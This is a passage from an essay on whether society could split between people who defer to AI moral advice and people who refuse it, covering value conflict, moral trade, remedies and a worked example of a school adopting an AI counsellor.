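Amodei has said that AI can overcome gaps and errors in its training data because truths form a "relatively simple web". *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) agrees that this can work for subjects like geography. A model that learns New York is east of San Francisco can infer that San Francisco is west of New York. But Queloz argues that values conflict, so knowing that honesty outweighed kindness in one case doesn't settle the next. If so, a model can't correct bad moral data by checking whether everything fits together.

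Queloz discusses Kaleido, an AI model that lists the values bearing on a situation and scores their relevance. Because GPT-4 generated its training data, the score mostly reflects how likely GPT-4 is to mention each value. Anna could not learn from even a perfect score how important her mother's wishes are to her. She could know everything that counts for and against the care home and still have to ask what she should do. Even if she resolved always to obey the chatbot, she would still have to decide when and how to act.

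This last point is correct but limited, since it applies equally to advice from a doctor or a priest. Anna has to make the decision, but she could still reasonably let advice settle most of it. The claim that values conflict has larger consequences. If it is true, Anna and Ben could choose differently without either being mistaken, so a gap between deferrers and refusers wouldn't prove that one group was wrong.

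Personalised advisers are one possible response. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, by Giubilini and others, proposes building them from language models. Leuenberger argues in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that such advisers would extrapolate cautiously from users' existing beliefs and leave users less room to grow. She prefers a general adviser that shows everyone competing views. Queloz replied in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that both kinds have basic limits.

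Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, defends personalised advisers provided they reason with users and confront them with gaps between their values and their behaviour. Queloz replies in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) with a concern about power, arguing that personalised advice can turn an injustice into a private challenge. For example, an adviser might coach Anna to manage her time better when the real problem is that her town has no affordable care. Queloz wants the norms behind such advisers to be open to public challenge.

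The adviser that is best for an individual may not be the best for preventing a split. A personalised adviser might keep Anna from rethinking her views, but it would leave deferrers as varied as they were before. A general adviser might help each user grow, but also lead millions of users to think about problems in the same terms.

### What a society gains and loses when groups diverge

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defended "experiments in living", through which a society can find out which ways of life work. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises his reasons for taking opponents seriously. Opponents may be right or partly right, and even if they are entirely wrong, arguing with them keeps one's own beliefs from becoming "dead dogma".

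Independence matters because it makes refusers more likely to disagree with deferrers when deferrers are wrong. Suppose each group gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no moral questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, refusers will disagree with deferrers on 21 of the 30 questions that deferrers get wrong. If refusers adopt the deferrers' view on half of all questions, they will disagree on only about 10 of the 30, and if everyone follows the same model, they will disagree on none. Refusers whose mistakes are unrelated will also be wrong on 21 questions that deferrers get right, so disagreement doesn't show who is right. It does give both groups a reason to recheck their answers.

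The Quakers, a small Protestant group with their own meetings and marriage rules, are a historical example of moral divergence. In 1776 the Quakers of the Philadelphia area forbade members to own slaves, while many of their neighbours still accepted slavery. Their separate institutions helped them hold an unpopular view, but they also traded and campaigned with outsiders. Nine of the twelve founders of the British abolition committee of 1787 were Quakers. However, people tend to look back favourably on minorities that turned out to be right, and some closed communities have used their separateness to hide abuse.

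A society benefits from such a group only if outsiders listen to it. Two groups that never talk can't correct each other, so a complete split would have the drawbacks of disagreement without its main benefit.

One harm of divergence is lost cooperation. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* reports a psychologist's finding that people who see smoking, risky sex or gun ownership as moral issues are less likely to support policies that reduce the harm but allow the behaviour. People who think taking AI advice is morally wrong might similarly oppose rules that would make it safer.

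Unequal power is another danger. Forethought points out that under majority rule, the majority can ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. For example, a majority of deferrers might close every public office with human staff to save a small amount of tax. If AI also made deferrers richer, refusers would find it harder to pay for alternatives.

Contempt can grow even when moral differences are small. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite research suggesting that hostility between political groups comes more from identity than from disagreement over policy. They also cite studies that link this hostility to self-censorship, and polarization to anxiety and depression, though such links don't show which causes which.

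The size of the moral gap between the two groups is a poor measure of its harm. A moderate gap could help a society find its mistakes if the groups still talk and have similar power, while a smaller one could do serious damage if one group despised the other and controlled services it needed.

### Moral trade

Groups can also gain from their differences without resolving them. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

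In the main example, Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, because he thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake and gives only about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. They make a deal in which Paul becomes a vegetarian and Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it, and neither has to change their mind.

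Moral trade can work even between direct opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to defend gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to support gun control. Since the donations would largely cancel out, they both give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can still make sense even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Rebecca would then see the two original donations as worth a net $500 to her cause. She should accept $2,000 for Oxfam instead if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

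Suppose deferrers in Anna's town campaign for public money to go to care homes, while Ben's church campaigns for it to go to families who look after their parents. If the campaigns mostly cancel out, both groups could instead spend their campaign money on visits to old people who have nobody.

Such deals are rare, and Ord notes there are almost no mechanisms for arranging them. Kaufman (2015), in *Ethics trading*, describes one he made with a vegan friend who missed cheese. Kaufman sometimes skipped meat he would otherwise have eaten, and the friend could then have some cheese. His earlier post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) discusses the trust this requires. Each side must believe the other will keep the bargain and wouldn't have done the same thing anyway.

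Forethought identifies two more problems with trade. People who know what others value can threaten to destroy it, which turns trade into extortion. Both sides also gain less from trade when they care about the same thing but want incompatible versions of it, like two people who worship different gods. Anna and Ben both care about where old parents live, so they might find it easier to trade over something else.

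Deference also makes moral trade harder to sustain. If Anna's values come from a chatbot, an update to the chatbot could change them and remove her reason for keeping the deal. Moral trade does not directly close a moral gap, but it gives the groups a reason to stay in contact, which works against the fourth condition for a lasting split.

### Remedies and how they could backfire

AI advisers could give reasons and several views. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* proposes an assistant that questions users, as Socrates did, instead of giving them verdicts. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes and colleagues similarly want advisers to inspire people to act morally, not just tell them how to act. Such advisers would reduce deference. They would also reduce the third condition, any tendency of the advice to push deferrers in the same direction.

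Giving reasons with a verdict probably isn't enough, since in experiments the reasons added little to the verdict's influence. Leaving out the verdict would matter more. Some people might welcome that, because they want to keep control. Park and colleagues found that people chose to have no AI adviser in 12% of choices when they would consult the adviser, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

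But most users who ask a chatbot to judge something want a verdict, and they could switch to a competitor that gives one. A list of views can also be biased, for example if it always begins with autonomy and leaves out religious duty.

A chatbot could show users how much they rely on it by telling them each month how often they had asked it to decide something for them. If this made them think more before accepting an answer, it would affect the second condition, durable change in people's judgments. The best evidence is that some of the people who donated their chat histories intended to rely on AI less after seeing the results, but people often don't act on their intentions.

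Showing users how often they defer compared with the average could make matters worse. In a 2007 experiment by Wesley Schultz and colleagues, Californian households that learned they used less electricity than their neighbours began to use more. People who seldom defer might likewise decide they could defer more. Companies would also have to analyse users' private moral questions to produce the figures, which could drive some users away.

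**Public services could remain usable without AI.** A benefits office or clinic, for example, could guarantee that anyone can reach a person. This would mainly protect refusers from unequal power. It would also keep them in the same institutions as everyone else, which would weaken the fourth and fifth conditions. There is little direct evidence that it would prevent a split, but most past refusers who formed lasting communities had their own institutions.

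The guarantee could strengthen the first condition, because refusing AI is easier when people lose less by it. That may be acceptable if an independent group is useful. A worse outcome would be an underfunded human service that only refusers used, which would separate them from other people and leave them worse off. Offering the service to everyone would reduce this risk.

**Schools and forums that mix the groups** act on the fourth condition by increasing contact, and on the fifth by making it harder for the groups to raise their children apart. Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues (2019) reviewed 27 randomised experiments on contact between groups and found that it usually reduced prejudice. None tested whether contact reduces racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25.

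The topic of conversation also matters. Erik Santoro and David Broockman (2022) had Democrats and Republicans talk to each other on video. Describing their perfect day made people feel warmer towards the other party, but the effect faded within three months. Discussing their disagreements had little effect. A shared football team might therefore improve relations between deferrers and refusers more than a debate about AI. Forcing children to mix could backfire if it led refusing parents to set up their own schools. Very close contact could also turn refusers into deferrers, which would remove the independent check on deferrers' mistakes.

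**AI tools for discussing disagreement.** Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built CONSIDER, a prototype that lets people argue with an AI about subjects such as abortion and immigration. The user chooses a topic and explains their view to one AI agent, which summarises it for them to confirm. A second agent writes a profile of someone with opposing values. A third argues with the user from that profile, and other models then analyse where the two sides agreed and differed. Writing the profile in advance should stop the AI from drifting towards the user's opinion.

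The aim is to clarify people's values, not to move them to the middle. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the AI. If CONSIDER worked, it could weaken the fourth condition by preparing people for conversations with real opponents.

Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but nobody has tested whether it has the intended effects. Users might come to prefer arguing with AI to arguing with people, treat the discussion as a contest to win, or become more entrenched. They might also adopt the AI's summary of their values as their own. A bigger problem for a split over AI advice is that refusers wouldn't use the prototype. Deferrers would practise on an AI's version of Ben, which might leave out what matters most to him.

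*AI Moral Enhancement* argues that moral improvement has so far come from people discussing morality with each other, and that AI should support these discussions. For example, a human facilitator could use AI to prepare a meeting that refusers would be willing to attend.

### A school system considers an AI counsellor

Suppose a school system has 10,000 pupils, and the parents of 2,000 of them refuse to let their children use AI. Each pupil brings two matters a year to the system's 25 counsellors, so each counsellor now handles 800 a year. Half of these matters are factual, such as how to change courses or apply to a college. The other half are personal, including moral questions such as whether to report a friend who is cheating.

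The system could let an AI counsellor answer the factual questions of the 8,000 pupils whose parents accept it. The AI would then handle 8,000 of the 20,000 matters, leaving 12,000 for the human counsellors. How this affects the other pupils depends on how many human counsellors the system keeps.

| Human counsellors kept | Matters per counsellor | Likely effect on pupils who don't use AI |
|---|---|---|
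| 25 | 480 | Shorter waits |
| 15 | 800 | No change |
| 10 | 1,200 | Longer waits |

The system could therefore cut up to ten posts without making refusers worse off. If it cut more, it would penalize them for refusing by making them wait longer.

Extending the AI to moral questions would save more money but make a split more likely. One model would advise thousands of children on how to live, while the remaining 2,000 would hear something different. If human counsellors handle these questions instead, pupils from both groups will get moral advice from the same people.

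Making the AI compulsory would be worse still, because more families might leave together, and that number matters more for a lasting split than the number who complain. In an invented example, if a quarter of the refusing families left in protest, their 500 children could fill a small school that also taught refusal. If the system offered an alternative and only one family in twenty left, their 100 children would be more likely to scatter among existing schools.

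American law might require the school system to offer some families an alternative to an AI counsellor. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with religious parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. Religious parents might make a similar claim about an AI counsellor. The school system would do better to offer everyone the choice, because exempting only religious families would give refusers a reason to organise along religious lines.

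The best argument for letting the AI handle personal matters is that some pupils might tell it things they would never tell an adult. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite research in which people feared judgment less when talking to a chatbot. A pupil who is being hurt at home might mention it while asking about a timetable, so even the factual version would need a reliable way to bring in a person quickly.

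On present evidence, the school system should start with factual questions, keep at least 15 counsellors and let any pupil see one without giving a reason. It could then test the wider version in randomly chosen schools, among families who agree to it, and compare how many pupils in danger the staff learn about. If they learned about many more with the wider version, that benefit would probably outweigh a small increase in the risk of a split. During the trial, the school system should also record how many families leave and ask pupils from both groups the same moral questions each year.
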